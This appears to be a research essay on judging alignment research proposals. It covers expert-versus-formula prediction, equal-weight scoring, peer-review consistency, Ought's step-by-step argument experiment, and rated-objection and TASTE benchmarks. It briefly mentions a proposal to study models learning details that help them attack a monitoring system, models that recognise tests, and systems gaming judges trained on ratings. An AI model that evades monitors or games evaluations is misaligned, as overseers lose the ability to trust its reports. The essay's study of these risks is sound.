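In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which prisoners in Illinois would reoffend after release. He chose 21 factors, such as whether a man had held a job before, scored each one 0 or 1, and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares these predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists. The simple sum was at least as accurate as either psychiatrist, and it gave a prediction for every prisoner, while the psychiatrists marked some as uncertain.

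The psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies like this in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and found that formulas were seldom worse than experts and often better. Later reviews of far more studies reached the same conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behavior and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the rest the two methods did about equally well.

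Choosing employees and students is a little more like choosing research projects. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 25 samples in which experts and formulas had predicted how well people would do. It measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. For job performance, the formulas averaged 0.44 and the experts 0.28. For students' grades, the figures were 0.58 and 0.48. The experts were less accurate even though they knew the jobs and organizations well and, in many of the studies, had information that the formula left out.

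The gap almost disappeared for academic outcomes other than grades, at 0.47 for formulas and 0.46 for experts. These outcomes included faculty evaluations and whether students finished their degrees, so they are probably the review's closest measures of success in research. But the experts' figure comes from only 161 students. In one sample of 38, faculty ratings did better than the formula, at 0.74 compared with 0.54.

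To test whether an expert notices something valuable that no formula includes, psychologists can fit a formula to the expert's own past verdicts. The formula estimates how much weight the expert usually gives each feature. Kuncel and colleagues report that such formulas consistently predict outcomes better than the experts they imitate. When experts depart from their usual weights because a case seems special, their predictions tend to get worse. Whatever they know beyond the formula typically adds little or nothing. This is fairly strong evidence against premise (3) for the kinds of judgment that psychologists have studied.

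### Adding up with equal weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that the formulas' success depends surprisingly little on well-chosen weights, which people can calculate only if they have many past cases with known outcomes.

One of Dawes's examples is graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the ratings faculty gave the same students a few years later. A formula using test scores, undergraduate grades and college selectivity reached 0.38 when researchers fitted its weights to past data and tested it on new cases. With equal weights, it reached 0.48. Usable committee ratings existed for only 23 of the 111 students, so the committee's figure is rough, but the pattern was the same in the other studies Dawes summarized. When 29 clinical psychologists tried to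 tell neurosis from psychosis from personality test results, only five did better than a formula with equal weights.

To apply the method to research proposals, reviewers rate each proposal $i$ on each criterion $j$. They then put the ratings on a common scale and add them up:

$$S_i=\sum_j z_{ij},\qquad z_{ij}=\frac{x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j}{s_j}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the original rating, $\bar{x}_j$ is the average rating on that criterion, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings vary. If lower numbers are better, as with cost, reviewers reverse the sign first.

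Suppose reviewers rated three proposals on importance, the chance of a clear result, and the quality of the experimental controls. The averages are 7, 55% and 6, and the standard deviations are 1, 15 percentage points and 2.65. The standardized ratings are in parentheses.

| Proposal | Importance (1–10) | Chance of a clear result (%) | Controls (1–10) | Sum of standardized ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
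| A | 8 (+1.00) | 40 (−1.00) | 5 (−0.38) | −0.38 |
| B | 6 (−1.00) | 70 (+1.00) | 4 (−0.76) | −0.76 |
| C | 7 (0.00) | 55 (0.00) | 9 (+1.13) | +1.13 |

Proposal C wins. If the reviewers had added the original numbers, B would have won with 80, but only because percentages vary more than marks out of ten. Doubling the weight on any one criterion leaves C in first place, but tripling the weight on importance puts A ahead. Averages from three proposals are crude, so in practice reviewers would calculate them from a larger batch.

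Equal weights work partly because errors in separate ratings tend to cancel out. Suppose there are $m$ criteria, each with a correlation of $r$ with the outcome and $\rho$ with each of the others. From the derivation Dawes gives, the correlation between the sum and the outcome is

$$R=\frac{mr}{\sqrt{m+m(m-1)\rho}}$$

If four criteria each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and are uncorrelated with one another, their sum has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. If the criteria have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, that figure is only 0.38. Reviewers therefore gain little by adding criteria that overlap heavily, just as an overseer gains little from ten papers that share an assumption.

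### What the formula leaves to the expert

Dawes argued that people are good at knowing what to look for and at rating it, but bad at combining the ratings. In one study he cites, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors rated various features of each biopsy and then gave an overall rating of the disease's severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

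A layperson could have added up the ratings in that study but could not have rated the biopsies. The same is true of the three proposals. Judging that C's controls deserve a 9 probably takes years of running experiments, and the ratings for importance depend directly on research taste. A formula therefore helps most with condition (3), knowing how to combine the answers. It doesn't make the separate questions any easier for people without training.

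A formula also can't supply a missing criterion, such as the oddness of the lies in the lie detector example, so someone has to think of it. Dawes gave chess as another case of knowing what to look for, since grandmasters consider no more moves than other experts but know which ones to look at.

Adding up ratings also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. This is reasonable if a proposal is slightly expensive or its sample is slightly small, but excellent controls cannot make up for a confused framing. Reviewers could reject any proposal with a confused framing before adding up the other ratings, provided that one of them recognizes the confusion.

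Separate ratings also help when people disagree about goals. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to a new type of bullet, and their opponents objected that it caused worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then asked the experts to rate each bullet on its power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each criterion mattered, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping people than the existing one and less likely to injure them seriously, and all the parties accepted it.

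An alignment team could divide its decisions in the same way. Its leaders would set the weights, and its researchers would predict how well each project would serve each goal. Denver was an easy case in one respect, because the winning bullet was better than the old one on every measure. When no project is best for every goal, the choice could depend on the weights.

### Why the formulas had an advantage

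Meehl compared experts and formulas only on questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Both had to use the same machine-readable information, and researchers judged them by their average success over many cases. Recht argues that under these rules a statistical formula wins almost by definition.

Take a group of cases that look identical on the available information, and suppose that a fraction $q$ of them turn out well. Anyone who follows Meehl's rules has to give every case in the group the same probability of success, $p$. If researchers score predictions by their squared error, the average penalty is

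$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$$

This is smallest when $p=q$, so the best prediction is the group's success rate, which an assistant can find by counting similar past cases.

Meehl knew that an expert might notice something the formula didn't include. He imagined a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A formula that uses only past attendance would still give a 90% chance of going, and anyone who had seen the leg would predict better. Meehl argued that experts who say a case is special should have to show how often they have been right when they said so before.

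This demand is sensible when there are many previous cases. But research proposals rarely come in large groups of similar ones, and many have some unusual feature that, like the broken leg, a formula would miss. Meehl also thought that expert judgment was indispensable for open-ended questions, which would include "What should we work on next?" He had formulas in mind for questions like "Will this probe catch 95% of the lies?"

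Formulas also go out of date when circumstances change. Kuncel and colleagues don't see this as a serious problem in hiring, because a formula still works after moderate changes in the correct weights, as long as none changes from positive to negative. They knew of no case where that had happened. It might happen in alignment, where a perfect score on an honesty test is a good sign in a weak model but could be a bad sign in a model that has learned to recognize tests.

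Burgess's prisoners could not change their pasts to get a better score, but an AI system trained on the ratings can tailor its research proposals to the criteria. A criterion that worked well on human proposals may therefore stop working once developers use it for training.

### When giving reasons makes judgment worse

Some experiments suggest that people judge less well when they have to analyze their judgments. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with experts'. Some of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, these students' ratings had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for students who gave no reasons.

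In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analyzed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion than a control group did, and so did those who evaluated every feature of every course. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons may settle on unimportant ones, and that people who evaluate many features may see less difference between the options. The second effect is more worrying for review by separate criteria, because reviewers would do much the same thing as the students who evaluated every feature.

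However, these experiments did not test Dawes's method, which would have put the students' separate evaluations into a formula. The students had to combine their reasons or evaluations into an overall preference in their heads, which is the step Dawes thought people do badly. The students also knew much less about jam than the experts, who had the vocabulary to describe small differences in taste.

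The MIT Press Reader points out that most of the students in the jam experiment tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions to any of them, so they may have forgotten or mixed up some of the tastes. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons immediately after tasting each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts'. Five students are too few to prove anything, but reviewers can consult a proposal while assessing it, so they don't have to rely on memory.

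Memory also matters in verbal overshadowing, an effect in which describing a face makes it harder to recognize. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked half of them to write a description of the robber. Those who did were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a lineup. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and dozens of colleagues later repeated the experiment (*Contribution to Alonga et al (2014). Registered replication report*, 2014). In 31 laboratories, people wrote the description right after the video and saw the lineup 20 minutes later, and the difference was only 4 points. Twenty-two of those laboratories also ran a version in which people waited 20 minutes after the video and wrote the description just before the lineup, and the difference was 16 points.

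Putting a perception into words can interfere with it, at least for a short time. This fits Polanyi's view that we recognize faces by relying on features we can't list. The effect is weak evidence about how people judge research proposals, which are already in words and can be reread. Reviewers worried about it could write down their overall impression before rating the separate criteria.

Evidence that people decide better without conscious thought has held up less well. In one well-known experiment, 60% of people chose the best of four cars after a distracting task, compared with 25% of those who thought carefully about the choice. The MIT Press Reader reports that many researchers could not reproduce the result, and that an experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage from distraction.

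Intuition could still help an overseer notice large errors. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, discusses the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's idea that intuitive estimates are rarely exact but usually not far off, whereas a small slip in a calculation can lead to an enormous error. Hogarth's example is a shopper who expects to pay about $100 and hears that the bill is $2,376.53. The shopper can't say what each item cost, but knows from the look of the cart that someone has made a mistake. Similarly, an experienced researcher who reads that the probability of scheming is 0.02% might sense that the figure is far too low and ask to recheck the assumptions.

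### When to trust an intuition

Whether to trust that researcher's intuition depends on how they acquired it. Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied how firefighters and other experienced people make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a person's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues about what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those clues. Chess meets both conditions, but picking individual stocks meets neither very well because prices already reflect most of what an investor could notice. Kahneman and Klein added that people can feel very confident in their intuition even when neither condition is met.

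Hogarth had made a similar distinction between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is quick and accurate, and "wicked" ones, where it is missing or misleading. People's own actions can make an environment wicked. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that certain customers will tip badly, pays them less attention, and gets small tips. A research lead who gives favorite projects the best staff and the most computing time might learn a similar false lesson when those projects succeed.

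Only some parts of alignment research meet the two conditions. Researchers who run several experiments a week can learn to spot a faulty control or a suspiciously good result, because they soon find out whether they were right. They get far less feedback on their choice of research directions, and hardly any on whether a framing is confused. The clues they rely on may also change with each generation of models. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, so a researcher's good intuition about experiments is only weak evidence of good intuition about which problems matter.

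This weakens the argument from taste, which assumes that an expert's undivided judgment is valuable and that an overseer loses that value by breaking the judgment up. If the expert never had enough feedback to develop good judgment about research directions, the overseer may not lose much by doing so.

The same shortage of feedback makes it hard to find out whether a formula works. Dawes estimated that fitted weights beat equal weights only if there are at least 15 or 20 past cases for each criterion. Fitted weights for five criteria would therefore need 75 to 100 research directions with known results, all judged by the same criteria. Equal weights avoid this requirement, but somebody still has to know whether each criterion counts for or against a proposal. Novelty, for example, could count either way, since a proposal may be new because nobody else was clever enough to think of it or because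 everyone else could see that it would fail.

Dawes was willing to use equal weights even where nobody could measure the outcome. He thought critics who expected experts to do better on long-term outcomes had found no evidence for this in 25 years. Choosing a formula on these grounds is reasonable if the alternative is an expert whose record is equally unknown, and anyone can at least see which ratings decided the result. But an overseer who does so is relying on the formula's success with parolees, patients and students, and has no direct evidence that it can pick good alignment research.

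### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tested how consistent reviewers' judgments were by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Since each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, they would have disagreed on about 35% if they had chosen at random. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted.

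The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them. The organizers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its whole review process. Reviewers were no less consistent than in the earlier experiment, even though the field had grown enormously since then.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence followed up on the papers from the 2014 experiment, which they had organized. They found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers, but did find one among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of merit, and accepted papers have similar scores, which makes any relationship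 harder to detect. Still, the result fits the idea that people can rule out bad research more reliably than they can pick the best.

Reviewers who read whole papers and discuss them are therefore not a very reliable standard for judging the alternatives. Neither experiment tested mechanical review, because both committees used the conference's normal process. To test it, organizers could have two committees judge papers as a whole and another two add up separate ratings, then compare how often each pair agrees. The pair that agreed more often would be more consistent, but its judgments could still be wrong.

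## Experiments on judging arguments piece by piece

The NeurIPS reviewers read whole papers, so their disagreements don't show how well people judge when each of them sees only a piece. In 2020 Ought, the non-profit that began the work on factored cognition, ran an experiment on this. In a later project, experts read whole arguments but scored several of their merits separately. Both projects are most relevant to confused framings, which people usually expose by arguing against them, as Einstein did with the magnet and the coil. An overseer who can't think of the objection must at least be able to tell a good objection from a bad one.

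### One step at a time

Ought reported its experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020). The arguments were about Roger Ebert's film reviews. A member of Ought's staff read a whole review and made a claim about it, for instance that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The staff member had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, they built the best case for it out of subclaims and short quotations from the review. Someone else who had read the review added quotations that undermined the case.

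Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with the quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the quotations supported subclaims and the subclaims supported the claim, with an average of about four steps per argument. Participants, who had not read the review, saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true given the evidence shown. This limits what they see more strictly than debate does, where the judge usually reads the whole exchange.

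Ought accepted a claim only if every step of its argument passed. At least four people judged each step, and the step passed if a chosen percentile of their estimates, such as the median, was above a threshold. Because accepting false claims was a worse mistake than rejecting true ones, Ought looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

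| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Correct verdicts | 55% | 65% | 69% |

People who saw only the claim were guessing, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. They still got 55% in the table because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, which probably also explains part of the improvement at depths 1 and 2. The difference between depths 1 and 2 is too small to mean anything. But ten true claims and one false claim were accepted at depth 2, which would rarely happen by guessing, so the participants could distinguish some good arguments from bad ones without seeing the whole argument.

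Participants disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. At depth 2, the best settings used the 1st percentile of the estimates, so in practice the most skeptical person at each step decided. With about 32 judgments per argument, a single estimate below 23% was enough to reject the claim. This rule rejected nearly all the false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. When Ought used the median estimate and a 75% threshold, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, and the share of correct verdicts fell to 55%. An overseer would not know in advance which settings to use. Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps.

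### What the steps left out

Ought also looked at why the verdicts went wrong. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The writer supported it with quotations in which Ebert calls them "rich kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the review would know that Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, because one of them has finished college and other details also suggest their age. But those details were scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal was limited to 200.

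Some true claims failed for a similar reason. One review describes a woman who puts up with a racist at work, a driver who blows smoke at her in traffic, and a stranger who spoils the novel she is reading. It is hard to tell from any single sentence whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly favorable. The details lose most of their meaning when quoted one at a time, as we would expect from Polanyi's account of clues.

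Another mistake had more to do with confused framing. A writer claimed that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that Ebert emphasizes the film's view of Chinese history, emphasizes its criticism of Communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that it is spreading despite the ban. Together these seem to imply the claim, but they leave out whether the political statement was what Ebert was glad about. In fact, he cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The participants saw the claim and all four subclaims but still missed the gap. The opponent couldn't point it out because opponents could only quote the review, and a quotation can't show that something is missing.

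Under the settings Ought used for this analysis, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them they overlooked missing evidence. A confused framing is hard to spot for a similar reason, because the false assumption behind it is often unstated. Ought proposed letting opponents write objections in their own words and expected larger trees to help with evidence that is spread out, but it had tested neither idea.

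The experiment was an easy test in some ways. Ought's staff knew its purpose and chose claims that suited small trees, and the claims stayed close to what the reviews said. Some participants also judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to prevent this and left out the judgments of people who said it had affected them. Evaluating conceptual research would require much longer arguments on less familiar subjects.

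Ought planned further experiments, but little seems to have followed. In a reply to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the rest of the work. In 2023 Ought turned its product Elicit into a separate company, which took most of the staff (Ought, 2023).

### Scoring an objection

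Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) argue in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that when neither experiment nor proof can settle a question, people can judge arguments about it more easily than they can judge the answers. For example, philosophers still disagree about utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most total welfare. But both sides can agree that "the theory breaks down when welfare is infinite" is a sensible objection. They can also agree that this objection is nearly irrelevant if the utilitarian was talking only about finite cases.

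The dataset pairs short texts that defend a position with objections to them, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. It had 951 rated objections, about half of them written by AI models. Raters read the position and the objection in full, usually for 5 to 15 minutes if they were short, and gave scores from 0 to 1:

- **Centrality:** how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
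- **Strength:** how far the objection refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the objection says is true.
- **Clarity:** how well a careful reader can pin down what it means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
- **Single issue:** whether it sticks to one point.
- **Overall:** how good the objection is, all things considered.

To set the overall score, raters start from centrality times strength, then adjust for insight, errors, clarity and padding as they see fit, rather than using a fixed sum like those Dawes recommended. The clarity score is there partly because of obfuscated arguments, whose flaws nobody can locate.

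One of the examples concerns the gap between "is" and "ought", the idea that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises. Someone claims to have bridged the gap like this:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie really ought to marry her.

The objection that premise 1 already contains an "ought" is plausible but wrong, because premise 1 only reports what somebody believes and could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. A better objection is that premise 2 contains a hidden moral claim, since accepting premise 2 means accepting that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. Three raters scored both objections, and Cooper and colleagues also report the scores that Claude Opus 4 gave the wrong one.

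| Score | Objection to premise 1 (raters) | Objection to premise 1 (Claude Opus 4) | Objection to premise 2 (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The model's scores matched the raters' on centrality, clarity and dead weight. Its scores were wrong on strength and correctness, where scoring well requires understanding why premise 1 is harmless. Separate scores make the mistake easy to find but, as in the biopsy study, they did not make the hard part of the judgment easier.

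The example also resembles the search for a confused framing, because the raters had to find which premise contained the hidden assumption. But somebody had already written both objections. Under the scoring rules, an objection gets credit for strength only through its specific arguments. One that only says the position fails to justify its claims should get zero, as should one that only appeals to what most philosophers think. An experienced researcher who felt that something was wrong with the argument but could not explain why would score zero. The dataset therefore tests whether people can recognize a good objection, but not the taste needed to think of one.

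### Eight hours of discussion

To find out how much the scores depend on who gives them, Cooper and colleagues had six people rate objections from the same set of 52, which addressed 19 positions. Four rated all 52, a fifth rated 43, and a sixth rated 23. They worked without seeing one another's scores, then discussed their differences in seven or eight hours of meetings and partly in writing. They were supposed to change a score only because of a point about the argument itself, not just because the others disagreed.

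The distance between two sets of scores was a weighted average of the differences:

$$
\begin{aligned}
d={}&0.5\,|\Delta\,\text{overall}|+0.2\,|\Delta(\text{centrality}\times\text{strength})|\\
&+0.1\,|\Delta\,\text{correctness}|+0.1\,|\Delta\,\text{clarity}|\\
&+0.05\,|\Delta\,\text{dead weight}|+0.05\,|\Delta\,\text{single issue}|
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\Delta$ means the difference between the two raters' scores. For very unclear objections, only the overall and clarity scores count. The raters' distances from the final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterward. GPT-5, the best model tested, was 0.169 from that average.

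Before seeing anyone else's scores, Emery Cooper rechecked most of their own against the ratings of AI judges. This alone reduced Cooper's distance from the eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because Cooper's views helped to shape that average. Still, it suggests that many of the first disagreements were slips that a second careful reading would catch, and that people did not converge only because they wore each other down over eight hours of discussion.

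Most of the large initial differences between raters came from reading a text differently or expecting a different amount of detail in a refutation. Some disagreements over correctness arose only because raters had estimated by eye how much of an objection was true. By the end, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters, which is still a sizable gap on a scale from 0 to 1. Occasionally the raters could find no concrete reason for a smaller gap in the middle of the scale, so part of the judgment behind those scores may have stayed tacit even after discussion.

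Three disagreements remained large:

- Raters read one text in different ways, and each kept finding the other reading implausible.
- One objection relied on an intuition. The position was that poverty doesn't make people unfree, because only interference by others can do that. The objection compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and claimed that the two are equally unfree to walk. Overall scores ran from 0.35 to 0.78.
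- One position called for forced ethnic mixing of neighborhoods, and the objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters disagreed about whether anyone who held the position would already have taken this into account. Overall scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70.

The raters agreed closely about the strength of one objection even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This is good evidence that arguments are easier to judge than answers, but it is a single case. Cooper and colleagues did not measure how much the raters disagreed about the answers, so we don't know how much easier the arguments were to judge. The raters also came from a small group of researchers with similar interests. If they all shared a confused framing, they could agree about every objection to it and still be wrong.

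Much of the remaining trouble came from missing context. For example, one position compares choosing a deaf embryo with deafening a newborn, and an objection to it appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it harms a particular person. Many people find this view attractive, but philosophers know of serious problems with it, and the objection looks much weaker to a rater who considers them. Cooper and colleagues conclude that people judge arguments more easily when they see them alongside the existing debate. This counts against low-bandwidth oversight, which deliberately removes most of that context. Ought's participants had far less context than Cooper's raters and disagreed a great deal, although they were also less expert and never discussed their answers.

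### Why centrality and strength had to be multiplied

The raters often could not agree on centrality and strength separately. Cooper and colleagues explain this with an objection to approval voting, a system in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. The objection is that approval voting fails some criterion, that the criterion is extremely important, and that approval voting is therefore bad. Approval voting does fail the criterion, but the criterion hardly matters.

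On one reading, the objection is to the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion. That claim is central, but the objection barely weakens it, so a rater might give 1 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. On another reading, the objection is to the claim that approval voting meets this particular criterion. It refutes that claim completely, but the claim is unimportant, so the scores are 0.1 for centrality and 1 for strength. The text doesn't show which reading is right. The raters gave up trying to resolve such differences and compared only the product of the two scores, which is 0.1 either way.

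The product has a clear meaning. It is the share of their confidence in the position that someone should lose on hearing the objection, if they had found the position convincing:

$$\text{confidence after}=(1-\text{centrality}\times\text{strength})\times\text{confidence before}$$

For example, a position might be that X and Y each have a 50% chance of being true, independently of each other, and that either one would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Disproving X would lower this by a third, to 50%, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. An objection that halves the chance of X has a strength of 1/2. It lowers the chance of Z by one sixth, the product of the two scores, to 62.5%.

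Splitting the judgment works here because the text makes clear exactly what the objection attacks. Where the text is unclear, splitting can make the result badly wrong if different people answer the two questions. In the approval voting example, one helper might assume the first reading and give 1 for centrality, while another assumes the second and gives 1 for strength. Each score is reasonable, but their product is 1, so a nearly worthless objection counts as a complete refutation. One person giving both scores would avoid this by sticking to one reading.

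This is a failure of recombination, and it can happen even when no one is relying on a skill they can't explain. An overseer could prevent it by having someone write down the claim under attack before anyone scores the objection. But someone then has to choose how to interpret the claim, and the raters found interpretations harder to agree on than almost anything else. They still kept both scores in the rubric, because scoring the two parts separately helped them think about an objection and understand one another's ratings. For people who can see the whole argument, dividing a judgment may be more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them.

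### How well models judge objections

By August 2026 the dataset, by then called LMCA, had grown to 1,461 objections and 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined it with two other tests to measure how well AI models reason about questions that have no checkable answer.

LMCA makes up 60% of the index. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. ACCoRD, which makes up 20%, tests whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent. If a model gives one probability for A and, when asked separately, a higher one for "A and B", at least one answer must be wrong. A person with no research taste could apply this check, which is rare for work that is so hard to judge. The check can expose bad reasoning, but a model with a confused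 view could still pass if the view were consistent. The last 20% is DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about situations such as dealing with a copy of oneself. Epoch AI notes that these questions have objectively correct answers.

A perfect model would not score 100, because the experts' ratings contain some noise. Judging by how well the raters agree with one another, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge would get about 85 on LMCA. The ceiling for the whole index is then

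$$0.6\times85+0.2\times100+0.2\times100=91$$

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, give or take 2.1. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 with no sign of leveling off, so later models have probably done better. Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of DTBench's questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to reach the LMCA ceiling about a year later.

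A model at that ceiling would agree with the experts about as closely as their own consistency allows. It could still be wrong, because LMCA, like the TASTE benchmark of research proposals, has no standard of correctness other than the experts' verdicts. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the objections, so a high score largely means agreeing with one person.

Models can learn these verdicts without learning the reasons for them. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), researchers trained a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on the experts' overall ratings alone. The model had to answer immediately with a digit from 0 to 9. On objections it had not seen, training closed about half the gap between it and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge.

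Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad objections. On one set of test questions, the untrained model gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written objections that the expert considered nearly worthless, but to only 10% of equally bad ones written by people. It may have scored some objections highly because they were fluently written. After training, the model gave none of these objections such a high score. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the objections, so the trained model had not simply memorized their phrasing, though it could still rely on other superficial clues.

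The trained judge is the opposite of what Ought was trying to build. It gives a single verdict with no steps that anyone could check, so people can trust it only because it usually agrees with an expert. The researchers hope to use such judges to train other models to reason better, but they expect those models to find many ways of getting high scores without reasoning well.

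## Whether researchers agree on good proposals, and whether models can learn their taste

Developers could treat research proposals the same way as objections, by collecting experts' verdicts and training a model to predict them without subquestions. This is the main alternative to decomposition, but it only makes sense if experts agree enough for a model to have something to learn. Baig and colleagues built TASTE, a benchmark of AI safety proposals, to measure how much experienced researchers agree and how well AI models can predict their preferences.

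### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The project began with 93 proposals that professional safety researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. The final set had 45 questions with three proposals each. One proposal would test whether an AI model that has worked inside a monitoring system learns details that would help it attack the system, such as how long the monitor takes to respond. It would compare attacks by a model that has read only the system's specification with attacks by one that has also seen records of its own earlier sessions.

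Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety took part, and four of them judged each set of three proposals. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical of an AI model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher). They also scored two parts separately: the research question with its expected result, and the approach. For each set, they rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They spent about 18 minutes judging a set alone and 12 minutes discussing it with a partner, then revised their scores.

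The instructions described the overall score as roughly the average of the two part scores, but told researchers to give more weight to whichever part mattered more in that area and to focus on getting the overall score right. The overall score was therefore a holistic judgment with some guidance. Baig and colleagues do not report how closely the part scores predict the overall score, or whether averaging the parts would have produced more agreement, though both could be checked with their data.

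A larger study suggests that judging particular qualities of a research idea is no easier than judging the idea as a whole. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists compared pairs of AI-written research ideas. When two or more people judged the same pair, they agreed 56.8% of the time on overall quality, 56.5% on significance, 55.9% on specificity, 54.4% on novelty and 53.8% on feasibility. These figures aren't comparable with those from TASTE, because the judges could also call a tie or reject both ideas. But if agreement is a sign of how easy a question is, dividing quality into these four parts fails condition (1), that each subquestion be easier than the original. Narrower questions, such as whether anyone has already published the experiment, might be easier.

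### Agreement in the clearest cases

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. With ties excluded, random guesses would agree half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
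| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement on every kind of verdict. Only verdicts that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion clearly beat guessing. These covered only about 60 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Averaging the partners' scores from before the discussion gave only 57%, which suggests that exchanging reasons helped in a way that pooling opinions did not.

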